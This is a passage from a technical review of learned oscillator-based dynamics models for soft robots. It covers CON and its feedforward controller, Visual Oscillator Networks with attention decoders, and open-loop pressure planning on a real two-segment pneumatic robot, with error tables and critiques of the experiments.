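| Soft robot, three segments | 0.1785 | 0.3373 | 0.1900 | 0.2148 | 0.2232 |

CON clearly had the lowest error only on the three-segment robot, where it was 6% below the next-best type of model. The plain neural ODE did best on the mass and the single pendulum, the simple RNN on the one-segment robot, and the GRU on the two-segment robot. Several models were practically tied on the double pendulum. CON was more consistent than the others, and its error was within 15% of the lowest on all six systems. On the one-segment robot, each neural ODE's error was more than twice the lowest.

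The appendix adds a seventh system, a simulated chemical reaction that spreads across a surface. This system has no inertia, so the researchers had to use a version of CON without velocities. The plain neural ODE's error on this system was about a third lower than CON's (0.0738 against 0.1110).

#### How many parameters the network has

For the mass on a spring, the dynamics model in CON has 34 parameters, compared with 3,368 in the plain neural ODE. The CON network has four oscillators, so its three symmetric matrices are 4-by-4 and have ten independent entries each, which makes 30 parameters. The vector b adds the other four.

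This advantage disappears when the model has to process commands. For the two-segment robot, the medium CON has 7,048 parameters and the plain neural ODE has 3,856. Only 116 of the CON's parameters describe the oscillators. The rest, which a person can't read, belong to two neural networks that convert commands into latent forces and back. A smaller CON with 676 parameters predicted this robot just as well (0.0996), but on the one-segment robot its error averaged almost twice the medium version's and varied widely between training runs.

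Although the model has only 34 parameters, none of them has to equal the simulator's mass or stiffness. The simulated system had one mass of 0.5 kilograms on one spring of 2 newtons per metre, and the model represented it with four coupled oscillators.

#### A faster approximation

Training CON is slow because a numerical solver has to take many small steps through the equation. Stölzle and Della Santina therefore also tested an approximation that holds the coupling forces constant over each short interval. Each oscillator then behaves like an ordinary damped spring under a constant force, and its motion during the interval has an exact formula.

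On the two-segment robot, this approximation raised the training speed from 0.60 to 1.12 steps per second and cut the time for a two-second rollout from 60 to 14 milliseconds. The error rose from 0.1008 to 0.1124. The approximation is less suitable for systems where the coupling forces dominate.

### The controller, term by term

The controller receives a picture of the target pose, which the encoder turns into target coordinates z_d. It also encodes each new camera image to get the present coordinates z (which are the network's x_w) and their rates of change ż. It then computes the latent force

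τ = K_w·z_d + tanh(z_d + b) + K_p·(z_d − z) − K_d·ż + K_i·∫ tanh(υ·(z_d − z)) dt

The first two terms, the feedforward part, equal the force the learned springs would exert at the target, so applying them holds the network there. With K_w = 2 and b = 1, holding one oscillator at z_d = 0.5 takes a force of 2 × 0.5 + tanh(1.5) = 1.905. If the oscillator is still at z = 0, its springs resist with tanh(1) = 0.762, and the remaining 1.143 pushes it towards the target. As the oscillator approaches, the resistance grows until the forces balance at 0.5, which is now in effect the bottom of the energy bowl.

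Zhong and Leonard's controller cancels the learned force at the current position and uses a virtual spring to reach the goal, whereas this feedforward term depends only on the target and uses the system's own springs. This lets a soft robot stay soft, because the controller doesn't have to replace the robot's natural elasticity with a stiff virtual spring.

The other three terms are feedback. The K_p and K_d terms add a virtual spring and damper, and the K_i term accumulates past error to correct for small inaccuracies in the learned springs. An ordinary accumulating term can build up a large force while the robot is far from its target, and then cause overshoot or instability. Here tanh limits how fast the term can grow. With υ = 1, an error of 0.1 contributes at a rate of almost 0.1, and an error of 5 at just under 1.

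The controller computes a latent force τ, but the robot needs a command such as a pressure or torque. The mapping g turns commands into latent forces, but it contains a neural network and has no simple inverse. Stölzle and Della Santina therefore trained a second network, the force decoder, to recover each training command u from its latent force g(u). The controller uses this decoder to turn τ into a command.

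Each command takes one evaluation of these formulas, with no search over future commands. Stölzle (2025), in *Safe yet Precise Soft Robots*, gives this speed as the reason for avoiding model predictive control. But the stability proof for CON covers only the network, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot remains stable when the encoder, controller and force decoder are in the loop.

### Controlling the simulated robot

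Stölzle and Della Santina first tried the controller on a simulated mass and spring with a commanded force, using a CON with one oscillator. The latent coordinate was almost proportional to the mass's true position, and the learned energy had its minimum at the true rest position. With only the feedforward term and damping, the mass came close to each target but kept a small offset. Adding weak proportional and accumulating terms removed the offset without overshoot.

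In the main test, the two-segment soft robot had to reach seven randomly chosen poses in turn. Each segment was 100 millimetres long, and its curvature ranged up to 5π radians per metre in either direction, or a bend of 90 degrees. The controller updated 100 times per second and used only rendered images of the robot and the target.

The researchers compared CON with the mechanical neural ODE. Both models had two latent coordinates, one for each command. The baseline used the same kind of feedback but had no feedforward term and no force decoder. Instead, the program converted forces to commands through a linear approximation of how commands affect the latent state. The table gives each model's image prediction error (again the square root) and the root mean squared error in curvature during the control test:

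| Model and controller | Image prediction error | Tracking error (rad/m) |
|---|---|---|
| CON, feedback and feedforward | 0.1628 | 2.12 |
| CON, feedback only | 0.1628 | 4.08 |
| Mechanical neural ODE, feedback only | 0.1104 | 2.88 |

CON's image error was 47% higher than the baseline's, but with feedforward its tracking error was 26% lower. An error of 2.12 radians per metre corresponds to a bend of about 12 degrees in one segment. This measurement includes the error while the robot is still moving towards each new target, so even a good controller can't have zero error. Much of the improvement came from faster responses, as the feedforward term cut response time by more than 55% compared with feedback alone.

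CON predicted worse than the baseline but controlled better because its controller could use the learned energy. Without the feedforward term, CON also controlled worse. Image error averages mistakes over all pixels and all moments of a motion, but the feedforward term only has to supply the right holding force at the target, and feedback can correct a moderate error in that force. Prediction error was also a poor guide to control in Watter and colleagues' pendulum test, where two models with similar prediction errors differed completely in control.

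The test is weaker evidence that oscillators are better for control than a neural ODE. The neural ODE controller had no feedforward term, although one could search the model numerically for a command that holds the target pose and use that as the term. The comparison also used only one sequence of seven poses and one trained model of each type.

The researchers chose those two models by different rules. They trained each type three times and kept the neural ODE with the lowest validation loss. For CON, they kept the run with the most even stiffness, because they had noticed that control worked worse when the learned stiffness was much greater in one latent direction than in the other. This choice may have favoured CON in the control test and may explain part of its higher image error. It also shows a practical use of a readable model, since the researchers could reject a poor candidate by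 examining its stiffness matrix before running the controller.

The small latent space probably raised CON's image error too. With eight latent coordinates, CON predicted the same robot with an error of 0.1008, but the controller used only two. Stölzle and Della Santina suspect that matching the number of latent coordinates to the number of commands makes forces easier to convert back into commands, but they did not test control with unequal numbers.

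### What the learned springs leave out

A person can plot CON's potential energy, find its rest point and compare both with the real system. Stölzle and Della Santina did this for the two-segment robot. They rendered it in many poses, computed the learned energy of each image, and compared the resulting plot with the simulator's only by eye. The learned energy was lowest at or very near the straight, hanging pose, as in the simulator, although the learned energy surface had a slightly different shape.

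The individual oscillators are harder to interpret because, as Krauss and colleagues point out, they aren't linked to the robot's physical layout or structural parts. For example, the simulated material had an elastic modulus of 20,000 pascals, but no entry of K_w gives that value. An engineer who replaced one segment with a stiffer one would not know which learned spring to change. A main aim of the later Visual Oscillator Networks was to tie each oscillator to a visible part of the robot.

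CON also assumes a single attracting rest point. A pendulum breaks this assumption because it can balance upright as well as hang, so CON can describe its motion only locally. For such systems, Stölzle and Della Santina suggest using the model near one rest pose. Impacts and sticking friction cause a different problem because the forces change abruptly. The researchers expect that feedforward control would probably do worse than feedback alone in these cases, since the learned springs would supply the wrong force.

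The model also requires the current image and its rate of change to contain everything needed to predict what happens next. This condition fails when something blocks the camera's view of part of the robot, or when the material has hysteresis, meaning that its response depends on how it moved earlier. Many real soft robots show some hysteresis, but the simulated ones did not. A stable model can also be inaccurate. In a later comparison with strain models, CON failed outside its training range.

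All of the 2024 experiments were simulated. In *Neural Linear Oscillator Networks and their Application to Soft Robots*, Liu, Shahabishalghouni and Della Santina (2026) tested a related model's predictions on real tentacle robots, but tested its controller only in simulation. Their model uses linear oscillators driven by a linear combination of the commands. Krauss and colleagues have since used a different oscillator model to control a physical soft robot.

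## Visual Oscillator Networks: drawing the learned masses and springs on the robot's image

CON's learned springs have no particular place on the robot. The Visual Oscillator Network (VON), which Krauss and colleagues released in 2025 and published in 2026, ties each learned mass to a region of the camera image of a real robot. An engineer can then draw the masses, springs and forces over a picture of the robot.

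The method adds a new decoder and a training loss to an oscillator model. The decoder computes which pixels each latent number helps to draw, and the loss makes the latent numbers move the way those pixels move.

### A decoder that shows which latent number draws which pixel

An ordinary image decoder builds a picture up from a small grid to a large one, applying the same filters everywhere. Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, point out that these filters have no information about their position in the image, so the network must learn a complicated function to draw an object in a particular place. Their decoder instead gives every pixel a copy of all the latent numbers and the pixel's own x and y coordinates. A small network, applied the same way across the whole image, then computes the colours. To draw a ball, it mostly has to compare the pixel's coordinates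 with the ball's.

This design also tends to produce latent numbers that behave like positions. Watters and colleagues trained 15 models with each kind of decoder on pictures of a circle in different positions. With the broadcast decoder, the latent numbers varied almost linearly with the circle's position even in the worst-scoring model, whereas the ordinary decoder mixed the two directions. When objects were small, the ordinary decoder's latent numbers often jumped as the object moved. Such jumps would be a serious problem for a dynamics model, because the latent velocity would spike while the robot moved smoothly.

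The attention broadcast decoder (ABCD) of Krauss and colleagues builds on this design and makes the latent numbers compete for pixels. Each pixel has a score s for every latent number and another for the static background. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

Suppose a pixel near the robot's tip has a score of 3 for latent number A, 1 for latent number B and 0 for the background. Their shares of the pixel are then about 84%, 11% and 4%. If A's score rises to 4, its share grows to about 94%, and the other two shrink to about 5% and 2%. Because one share can grow only if others shrink, the latent numbers are encouraged to specialise in different parts of the robot. The attention map of A is its share at every pixel.

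*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020) had already separated the objects in a scene by making groups of latent numbers compete in this way, with each group describing one object. A soft robot is a single continuous object, so ABCD makes individual latent numbers compete for parts of it.

The background has its own learned parameters, which don't depend on the latent numbers, so it can draw only what stays the same from frame to frame. Krauss and colleagues lowered the learning rate of the encoder and dynamics model, so each training step changed them less. This made the scenery more likely to be stored in the background parameters than in the latent numbers. They also added a consistency loss, which penalises attention that changes at a pixel where nothing moves. Without it, a latent number's map could shift across an empty wall while the picture stayed correct, and the map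 would no longer show where the robot is.

In the trained models, the attention maps separated the robot from the background accurately, and the boundary was sharpest in the VONs. At the robot's base, attention shifted gradually from the latent numbers to the background. This makes sense mechanically, because the base of a fixed robot hardly moves and its pixels are almost part of the background. The separation relies on a still scene, since a person walking behind the robot would be neither robot nor fixed background. Krauss and colleagues name changing backgrounds as a direction for later work.

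### Turning latent numbers into masses

VON uses the damped oscillator from the background section in matrix form:

M·z̈ + D·ż + K·(z − z₀) = B(u)

Here z₀ is the learned rest position and B(u) is the force from the air pressures. Unlike CON, VON has no tanh term, so its springs are linear. Training keeps K and D positive definite and the masses positive, which gives VON the same kind of stability guarantee as CON.

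Krauss and colleagues then group the latent numbers in pairs, so ten numbers become five masses, each with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. They must also tie each pair to a position in the image, because training could otherwise produce a "horizontal" coordinate that describes, say, how far the whole robot has stretched.

The program places each mass in the image using the attention maps of the mass's two latent numbers. It averages the pixel positions, weighting each by its squared attention. For example, if a map has only two active pixels, one at height 10 with attention 0.8 and one at height 20 with attention 0.2, the ordinary weighted average is 12, while the average with squared weights is 10.6. Squaring keeps the mass near the region it mainly draws, because faint attention elsewhere on the robot pulls it less towards the middle.

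The attention coupling loss compares these image positions with the latent coordinates. Suppose one latent unit corresponds to 20 pixels, and mass B is 4 pixels to the right of mass A and 12 pixels below it. The loss is lowest when B's latent coordinates differ from A's by 0.2 horizontally and 0.6 vertically. If the robot bends and B moves 5 pixels further right relative to A, the horizontal difference has to grow by 0.25 to keep the loss at its lowest. The latent coordinates therefore show how the masses are arranged relative to each other, and the attention maps show where they are on the robot.

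The pasting decoder in physics-as-inverse-graphics guaranteed this kind of match for separate objects. VON has no separate objects to paste, and its loss only encourages the match. Training balances that loss against the image errors, so the latent arrangement follows the picture only approximately.

The match between latent and image positions also gives each force a direction. In CON, a force of +2 on a latent number has no particular direction on the robot. In VON, a positive force on a mass's horizontal coordinate pushes it towards one side of the image, so the program can combine the two components into an arrow and draw it at the mass's position. The diagrams of Krauss and colleagues contain three kinds of arrow:

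- the actuation force B(u), which comes from the air pressure
- the stiffness force −K·(z − z₀), which pulls the robot back towards its rest pose
- the inertial force M·z̈, which points in the direction the mass is accelerating

A marker's size shows the mass, and the width of the line between two markers shows the stiffness of the spring that joins them.

One diagram shows the one-segment robot as air pressure pushes it towards the lower right and the springs pull it back towards rest. The springs pull harder than the air pushes, so the tip accelerates to the left. An engineer can see from the arrows why the model predicts this motion. A Koopman matrix would give the same kind of prediction, but its entries would not show which part came from the air and which from the material.

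### The recordings and the prediction test

Krauss and colleagues trained separate models for a one-segment and a two-segment pneumatic robot, using 15 minutes of video (about 54,000 frames) for each. Each segment of the two-segment robot has three air chambers. They inflate two of the three together, which leaves four independent pressures across both segments and keeps the robot moving in a plane that faces the camera, as they explain in their follow-up paper on control.

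Anyone can repeat the training using *Dataset for "Learning Visually Interpretable Oscillator Networks for Soft Continuum Robots from Video"* (2025), which contains 31.3 gigabytes of raw video and pressure recordings, processed training data and the processing script. The recordings include sudden pressure steps and oscillating pressures.

The researchers tried different numbers of masses and report that three were enough for the one-segment robot and five for the two-segment robot. They stopped training the VONs after 100 passes through the data because this made these models generalise better to new recordings.

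The prediction test used the half-second rollouts described in the background section. The estimate of the starting velocity needs the following frame, so a controller running live would have to wait for that frame or use another method. The table gives the average image error for the two-segment robot over 50 test sequences, multiplied by 1,000:

| Dynamics model | With an ordinary decoder | With ABCD | Reduction |
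|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman | 5.66 | 0.984 | 5.8 times |
| Oscillators | 22.7 | 6.56 (the VON) | 3.5 times |

(These errors can't be compared with those in the CON table, which are square roots and come from simulated robots.)

The models with ABCD were worse at predicting the next frame, but their errors grew more slowly, so they were more accurate by the end of the rollout. Jaques and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with their three balls. Krauss and colleagues also measured how much the robot's predicted outline overlapped the real one and found the same trend. The improvement is therefore in the robot's predicted shape rather than in details of shading.

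On the one-segment robot, the plain oscillators had a lower error than the VON (0.246 against 0.574, on the same scale as the table). Both errors are small, and all four models predicted this robot's shape accurately. The most likely explanation is that an ordinary decoder already handles a simple bending motion well, so the constraints that make the VON readable reduce accuracy somewhat and bring little benefit.

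The table also shows that the best model of the two-segment robot was not the one with readable mechanics. The Koopman model with ABCD had less than a sixth of the VON's error, and even the Koopman model with an ordinary decoder did slightly better than the VON. The two kinds of dynamics are more alike than their names suggest. With time steps of 0.02 seconds, the example oscillator from the background section updates as follows:

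x_new = 0.99·x + 0.0192·v

v_new = −0.5·x + 0.96·v

This is multiplication by a fixed 2-by-2 matrix, as in a Koopman model. A linear oscillator network is in effect a Koopman model whose matrix must correspond to masses, springs and dampers, whereas an ordinary Koopman model can use any matrix that fits the video.

The gap between 0.984 and 6.56 is therefore a rough measure of how much accuracy was lost on this robot by making the model readable as masses and springs. It is rough because the VON also had to satisfy the coupling loss, which aligns the oscillators with the image. Krauss and colleagues did not report a model with ABCD and oscillators but without that loss, so we can't separate the effect of using oscillators from the effect of aligning them. Some of the gap may also come from the training method. In the follow-up, which trained on longer rollouts and changed several other details,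 Krauss and colleagues report 1.71 for the VON and 0.523 for the Koopman model with ABCD, on a modified version of the dataset.

An engineer would need these errors in millimetres to decide whether the robot can, for example, put its tip into a hole. None of them can be converted because the recordings contain no measured tip positions. Krauss and colleagues suggest adding such measurements, along with views from other angles.

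### Reading the five-mass chain

In the VON for the two-segment robot, the five masses form a chain along the robot's axis. One mass lies towards each end. The other three sit close together near the piece that connects the two segments, and the springs between them are very stiff.

An engineer could read this chain as a flexible part, then a stiff part, then another flexible part. This matches the real robot, in which a stiff connector joins two soft segments. Masses joined by very stiff springs move almost as one body, as the connector does. Like the real robot, the chain also lengthens when the pressure rises and shortens as the robot returns to rest.

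Krauss and colleagues chose the number of masses and arranged the latent numbers in pairs, but they gave the model no information about the connector or about which masses should be neighbours. An engineer who had the video but not the design drawings could have used the diagram to guess that the middle of the robot is stiffer than the rest.

The stiffness of the cluster is better evidence for this guess than its position. An attention map that spreads over the whole robot will have its centre near the middle, where the connector is. A robot with its stiff piece nearer to one end would provide a clearer test. Training the model several times to see whether the same chain appears would also help, since the published diagram shows one trained network.

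Mechanics also suggests a chain. Cosserat rod theory, a standard description of long flexible bodies, treats the body as a continuous line of thin slices that can bend, twist, shear and stretch relative to one another. Krauss and colleagues describe such a rod as an infinite chain of coupled oscillators, and the five masses as a short approximation to it.

Licher, Bartholdt and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Model-Predictive Control of a Soft Continuum Robot*, started instead from the Cosserat equations. Their model of a one-segment robot has 72 state variables and covers motion in three dimensions. The one-segment VON covers motion in one plane and has 12 state variables, two coordinates and two velocities for each of its three masses. Because the Cosserat equations already contained the mechanics, the researchers needed only about 10 seconds of recorded motion and 42 static poses to find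 the remaining parameters.

The equations were too slow for control, so Licher and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate them, which made prediction up to 44,800 times faster. In simulation, their controller kept the tip within 3 millimetres of its target (2.3% of the robot's length), and it was about as accurate on the real robot. It also re-estimated the robot's bending compliance (how easily it bends) while the robot was running, and an engineer can compare that value with a bench test. VON doesn't need an expert to derive its equations, but its stiffnesses are in latent units. Video doesn't determine their overall scale, just as it doesn't determine the scale of the energy in Zhong and Leonard's model. The diagram is therefore safer for comparing parts of the robot than for reading off a value.

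### What the drawing omits or alters

Krauss and colleagues left the damping forces out of the diagrams to avoid clutter. The forces drawn on a mass therefore don't quite add up to its mass times its acceleration, although they would in the textbook free-body diagrams that these resemble. Suppose the air pushes a mass to the right with a force of 1.2, the springs pull it left with a force of 2, and the mass is still moving right, so that damping resists with 0.3. The inertial arrow then shows 1.1 to the left, while the two forces in the diagram add up to only 0.8 to the left. An engineer who checked the sum might mistake the missing damping for an error in the model.

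The diagrams also omit the springs that connect the masses to the ground, meaning to fixed points that don't move with the robot. Their effect can be large. Take two masses that move along a line, with this stiffness matrix:

K = [5, −3; −3, 4]

The −3 represents a spring of stiffness 3 between the masses, which the diagram would show as a line. The sums of the rows, 5 − 3 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, are the stiffnesses of the springs connecting each mass to the ground, which the diagram would not show. If both masses move one unit to the right, the spring between them doesn't stretch, and all the force pulling them back comes from the undrawn springs to the ground.

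The real robot is held only at its base, but the learned model can have springs connecting masses anywhere along the robot to the ground. These ground springs stand in for the fixed base, and probably also for some of the material's resistance to bending. An engineer who doesn't know their values can't tell how much of the robot's stiffness the visible lines account for. Krauss and colleagues propose building a fixed base into the model, or adding other constraints, to bring the learned parameters closer to physical quantities.

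The researchers also spread the masses out by a factor of 1.75 around their shared centre to make the diagram easier to read, so a mass 4 pixels from the centre appears 7 pixels away. This preserves the order of the masses and the directions between them, but it makes the end masses look closer to the ends of the robot than they are and the stiff cluster look less tightly packed. The photograph underneath is sharper than the 32-by-32 images the model works with, which makes the model look more precise at locating things than it is.

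Some diagrams colour the robot's edge to show which way it is accelerating. According to the caption, this colouring comes from the model, although the text describes it as the real acceleration in the image. The program takes the latent accelerations, extrapolates the latent state and decodes the result into a picture. Krauss and colleagues report that the inertial arrows agree reasonably well with the colouring. This shows that the arrows point the same way as the motion the decoder draws, but not that the forces match the robot's motion. Checking that would require a comparison with accelerations measured from the video.

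The arrows also lie only in the image plane. For a robot that also bends towards the camera, Krauss and colleagues suggest using several cameras and oscillators with three coordinates. The resulting network would resemble the finite element models engineers already use.

### Extending a bend beyond the training video

Krauss and colleagues also tested whether the latent numbers still made sense outside the range of the recordings. They took two latent states of the two-segment robot, ten frames apart, from a movement in which it swung from a bend to the left to a nearly straight pose. They then continued in the same direction:

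z_extra = z_first + α·(z_second − z_first)

The formula gives the second state when α = 1 and goes beyond it when α is larger. If a latent coordinate rises from −4 in the left bend to 0 in the straight pose, then α = 2 gives 4 and α = 3 gives 8. The researchers decoded the states for α = 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3.

With ABCD, both the Koopman model and the VON produced images of the robot moving past the straight pose and bending to the right. At α = 3, it bent further than in any of the recordings. With an ordinary decoder, both models stayed near the straight pose and their images became noisy.

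The researchers credit the attention mechanism for this difference, but they changed the whole decoder in the comparison. ABCD also gives each pixel its coordinates, and Watters and colleagues had found that a broadcast decoder without attention maps improved extrapolation in latent space. Testing that decoder in place of ABCD would show how much the attention mechanism adds.

In poses the model had never been trained on, the VON's stiffness force still pointed back towards the rest pose and grew as the bend became larger. The growth follows from the equation, because the force of a linear spring rises in proportion to distance. The direction is more informative, since it means the force still made sense when drawn on the image. A real silicone segment might stiffen sharply at such a bend, and the VON's springs could not represent that.

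A plausible picture also doesn't guarantee that the robot can take the shape it shows. The air chambers may be unable to produce the bend, or the material may bulge in a way the decoder doesn't draw. Krauss and colleagues leave this question open and call for experiments outside the training range and tests of the model in a controller.

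## Driving a real soft robot without camera feedback

Krauss and colleagues then tested their models in a controller for a real two-segment robot. The segments are silicone tubes 130 millimetres long, joined by a rigid 21-millimetre connector. The controller planned up to 20 seconds of air pressures in advance, and the robot carried out the whole plan without correction. The researchers used the camera footage only to score the result.

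This is a severe test of a model because every predicted state builds on the one before. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, give a limit on how far the errors can grow. Suppose the model is wrong by at most ε in one step, and the system can stretch a difference between two states by at most a factor L per step. After K steps, the error is at most

ε·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

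Suppose ε = 0.001 and the plan has 100 steps, which take two seconds at 50 commands per second. The limit is then 2.61 for L = 1.05, 0.1 for L = 1, and 0.02 for L = 0.95. When L = 0.95, old errors fade as new ones arrive, so the limit never exceeds 0.02, however long the plan is.

Many soft robots are closer to the last case, because their material drains energy and pulls them towards a pose that the pressures determine. A survey, *Model Based Control of Soft Robots* (2021), notes that open-loop commands from a learned model are inherently stable for robots that meet a certain condition. But if the model is wrong about the pose that a pressure produces, a stable robot still settles in the wrong pose.

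### From target pictures to air pressures

A person supplies one or more pictures of the robot in the desired poses. The program then plans the pressures as follows:

1. The encoder turns each picture into latent coordinates. These are the waypoints, which the program spaces evenly over the planned time.
2. The program runs a rollout from the robot's starting state under a trial sequence of pressures.
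3. It computes a cost, which is high when the rollout is far from the waypoints or the pressures jump.
4. It calculates how the cost would change if each pressure rose slightly, adjusts all the pressures to lower the cost, and returns to step 2.

For a move to a single pose, the cost without the penalties on pressure jumps is

J = average of ‖z − z*‖² + 0.002 · average of ‖ż − ż*‖²

where z* is the target's latent position and ż* its velocity, which is zero for a static pose. The program first divides all the errors by a typical spread of the model's latent numbers, averaged over all of them. The same weights then suit every model, and the latent numbers keep their sizes relative to one another. When there are several waypoints, the target at each moment is either the next one or the one closest in time.

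Step 4 is gradient descent through the rollout. Suppose a force F₁ and then a force F₂ each act on a free 1-kilogram mass for 0.02 seconds. The step rule in the background section gives a final position of x = 0.0008·F₁ + 0.0004·F₂, where F₁ has twice the effect because it has longer to act. To move the mass farther, gradient descent raises F₁ twice as much as F₂. A 20-second plan for the robot has almost 4,000 adjustable numbers, four pressures at each of 999 steps.

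In an earlier study, *Visuo-dynamic self-modelling of soft robotic systems*, Monteiro, Shi and colleagues (2024) did this search on images. They trained a recurrent network on about 90 minutes of video and used it for open-loop control of a soft arm with six pressures. Their program compared predicted and target images pixel by pixel. When a thin arm doesn't overlap the target, moving it slightly closer leaves the pixel error unchanged, so the optimiser gets little guidance. They therefore used dual annealing, a search method that also tries distant alternatives, and simplified the problem by optimising the pressures at only a few moments.

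Their arm matched many target shapes reasonably well, including some drawn by hand, but it was least accurate at the tip. In one test, the arm had to fit its tip between two imaginary walls. The model predicted a clear path, but the real arm crossed the walls. The optimiser also sometimes matched more pixels but fit the overall shape less well. Monteiro and colleagues suggested using the model's latent representation to improve the comparison. We can't compare their errors with those of Krauss and colleagues, because the robots and the image processing differed.

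#### Designing targets in a live simulator

A controller that takes pictures as targets needs pictures of the target poses, including poses that nobody has filmed. Krauss and colleagues built a live simulator to produce them. A person moves sliders that set the air pressures and sees the robot pose that one of the learned models predicts. Saving a pose stores its picture, which each model can encode in its own latent coordinates.

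The sliders also go beyond the recorded pressures, so a person can design a stronger bend than any in the training video. But the picture is only one model's prediction, and the real robot may not be able to match it exactly.

### Training the models for long plans

Krauss and colleagues compared three kinds of dynamics: a Koopman model, oscillators, and a general neural network that predicts the next latent velocity. They trained each with an ordinary decoder and with ABCD, the attention decoder, which made six models. The VON is the model that combines oscillators with ABCD. All six learned from 15 minutes of video in which the pressures varied smoothly between 0 and 86 kilopascals. The researchers tested them on a separate 15-minute recording with sudden pressure steps.

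They also made three main changes to the training. The first was a multi-step loss, which compares a whole rollout with the video instead of only the next frame. The model therefore trains on its own slightly wrong predictions, which are the inputs it will receive during planning. The rollouts get longer as training goes on. In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, recurrent models also predicted distant states much better after retraining on long-range predictions.

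The second change was a simpler rest-state loss, applied to all six models. It trains each model to encode the image of the resting robot as the model's rest position and to predict that the robot stays there at rest pressure. Many plans start from rest, so if a model predicted a slow drift there, those plans would begin by correcting a movement that the robot isn't making.

The third change, implicit damping, affects only the oscillators. An ordinary time step calculates the damping force from the old velocity:

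v_new = v − Δt·(d/m)·v

With Δt = 0.02, m = 1 and d = 150, this gives v_new = −2v, so the velocity reverses and doubles at every step although the damper should slow the mass down. Implicit damping uses the new velocity instead:

v_new = v / (1 + Δt·d/m)

The same numbers now give v/4, and positive damping always slows the mass. The matrix version that Krauss and colleagues print uses only the diagonal of the damping matrix. If the code does the same, the learned dampers between different masses have no effect on the predictions, so an engineer should check the code before interpreting those dampers.

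### Thirty-one trajectories on the real robot

The tasks ranged from holding one pose to following a 20-second sequence:

| Task | Trajectories | Duration | Waypoints, with start | Source of target pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pose, within recorded range | 9 | 2 s | 2 | Video frames |
| Single pose, slightly beyond recorded range | 6 | 2 s | 2 | Simulator, plain Koopman model |
| Sequence, normal speed | 5 | 4 s | 8 | Simulator, plain Koopman model |
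| Sequence, fast | 3 | 3 s | 8 | Simulator, plain Koopman model |
| Upswing beyond recorded range | 3 | 3 s | 3 | Simulator, plain Koopman model |
| Long sequence | 5 | 20 s | 22 | Simulator, VON |

The single-pose tasks included moves from rest to a pose, from one pose to another and back to rest. The researchers scored each run by the image error at the waypoints, or over all frames after the start for single poses. The next table leaves out the upswings, which failed for a reason explained below. It gives the average image error multiplied by 1,000:

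| Dynamics model | With an ordinary decoder | With ABCD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman | 12.8 | 5.45 | 57% |
| General network | 12.5 | 10.3 | 18% |
| Oscillators | 9.60 | 6.55 (the VON) | 32% |

With the upswings included, the VON had the lowest error, at 9.80, and the Koopman model with ABCD came second, at 10.3. The VON led only because of three trajectories that went badly; on the other 28, the Koopman model's error was 17% lower. Krauss and colleagues rank the Koopman model first overall.

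These results support the ABCD decoder most strongly, because it reduced the error with every kind of dynamics. The evidence for readable masses and springs is weaker, because the best model overall had no springs to read. Among the models with an ordinary decoder, though, masses and springs gave the lowest error, which suggests that a mechanical structure helps when the decoder doesn't organise the latent numbers well.

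The optimiser also made no special use of the springs. It followed gradients through all six models in the same way, whereas the controller for CON calculated a holding force directly from the learned energy. A VON would allow a similar calculation, because the force needed to hold a pose z* is K·(z* − z₀), but Krauss and colleagues didn't test whether this would improve control. They also compared only one trained network of each type, so another training run could easily reverse a difference as small as that between 9.80 and 10.3.

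#### What the scores can hide

The plain Koopman model's decoder generated the target images for half of the 28 trajectories. This should have helped that model, since its encoder and decoder were trained together. It still had the highest average error, so the choice of targets doesn't explain why the models with ABCD did better. The five long sequences are a greater concern, because the VON generated their targets and was also one of the models tested. Using recorded frames as targets for every task within the recorded range would remove this problem.

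The image errors can't be converted into millimetres here either, and they don't always reflect how far the robot was from its target. A decoded target may be slightly blurred, which adds to the error even when the robot is in the right pose. The error also hardly grows once the robot's tip no longer overlaps the target, so a large miss can give about the same error as a moderate one.

By contrast, *A Flow Matching Framework for Soft-Robot Inverse Dynamics* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tip error of 5.0 millimetres for a simulated 400-millimetre robot tracking circles and letter-like shapes in open loop. But the model learned from tip positions and velocities, and doesn't have to infer the robot's state from images.

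Krauss and colleagues' results also cover only one robot moving in one plane, and none of the tasks involved carrying or touching anything. A weight at the tip would change the pose that each pressure produces, and an open-loop controller couldn't correct for that. Krauss and colleagues propose adding sensor feedback in future work.

### Why the upswings failed

In the upswing tasks, the robot had to swing to poses outside the recorded range. The objective included only the errors at the waypoints, so the optimiser could choose any path between them. The planned pressures changed rapidly, and the measured pressures lagged behind.

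The planned pressures go to a separate controller that regulates the air in each chamber. This controller updates 1,000 times per second, but air still takes time to flow in and out. Krauss and colleagues trained their models on measured pressures, so the models describe how the robot responds to a pressure it has already reached and leave out the delay in reaching it. The optimiser penalises large pressure jumps to keep the plans within the pressure controller's limits, but the penalty wasn't enough here. In a fast sequence with gentler changes, the measured pressures followed the plan well.

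Krauss and colleagues consider the slow pressure controller the likely cause, but the target poses were also outside the training range, so model errors may have contributed. Rerunning each model with the measured pressures could separate these causes. If the model then predicted what the robot did, the pressure controller would be the cause. The researchers recommend including the pressure controller in future models so that the optimiser can avoid plans the hardware can't carry out.

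### Testing the training choices

To find out which design choices mattered, Krauss and colleagues trained seven more VONs, each with one change. One left out the multi-step loss, another the rest-state loss, and a third implicit damping. A fourth used a linear formula instead of a neural network to turn pressures into forces. A fifth used a weighted sum of the mass and stiffness matrices for damping instead of a separate matrix. The last two changed the weights in the loss. One gave priority to predicted images, and the other made the term that keeps the latent numbers in a sensible range 100 times stronger.

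They tested these models on recorded data rather than on the robot. They took 50 target poses from the recording with pressure steps, planned the pressures for each pose, and compared them with the recorded pressures. The full VON's pressures were wrong by 15.44 kilopascals on average, about 18% of the recorded range. The seven altered models averaged 22.08 kilopascals. The full VON also had the lowest image error in long rollouts, 1.71 against an average of 4.92 for the altered models (both multiplied by 1,000).

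Krauss and colleagues conclude from this that all seven choices contribute to accurate control. This is plausible, but each version was a single trained network, and networks trained in the same way can differ by chance. Repeating each training run several times would show which of the seven effects are reliable.

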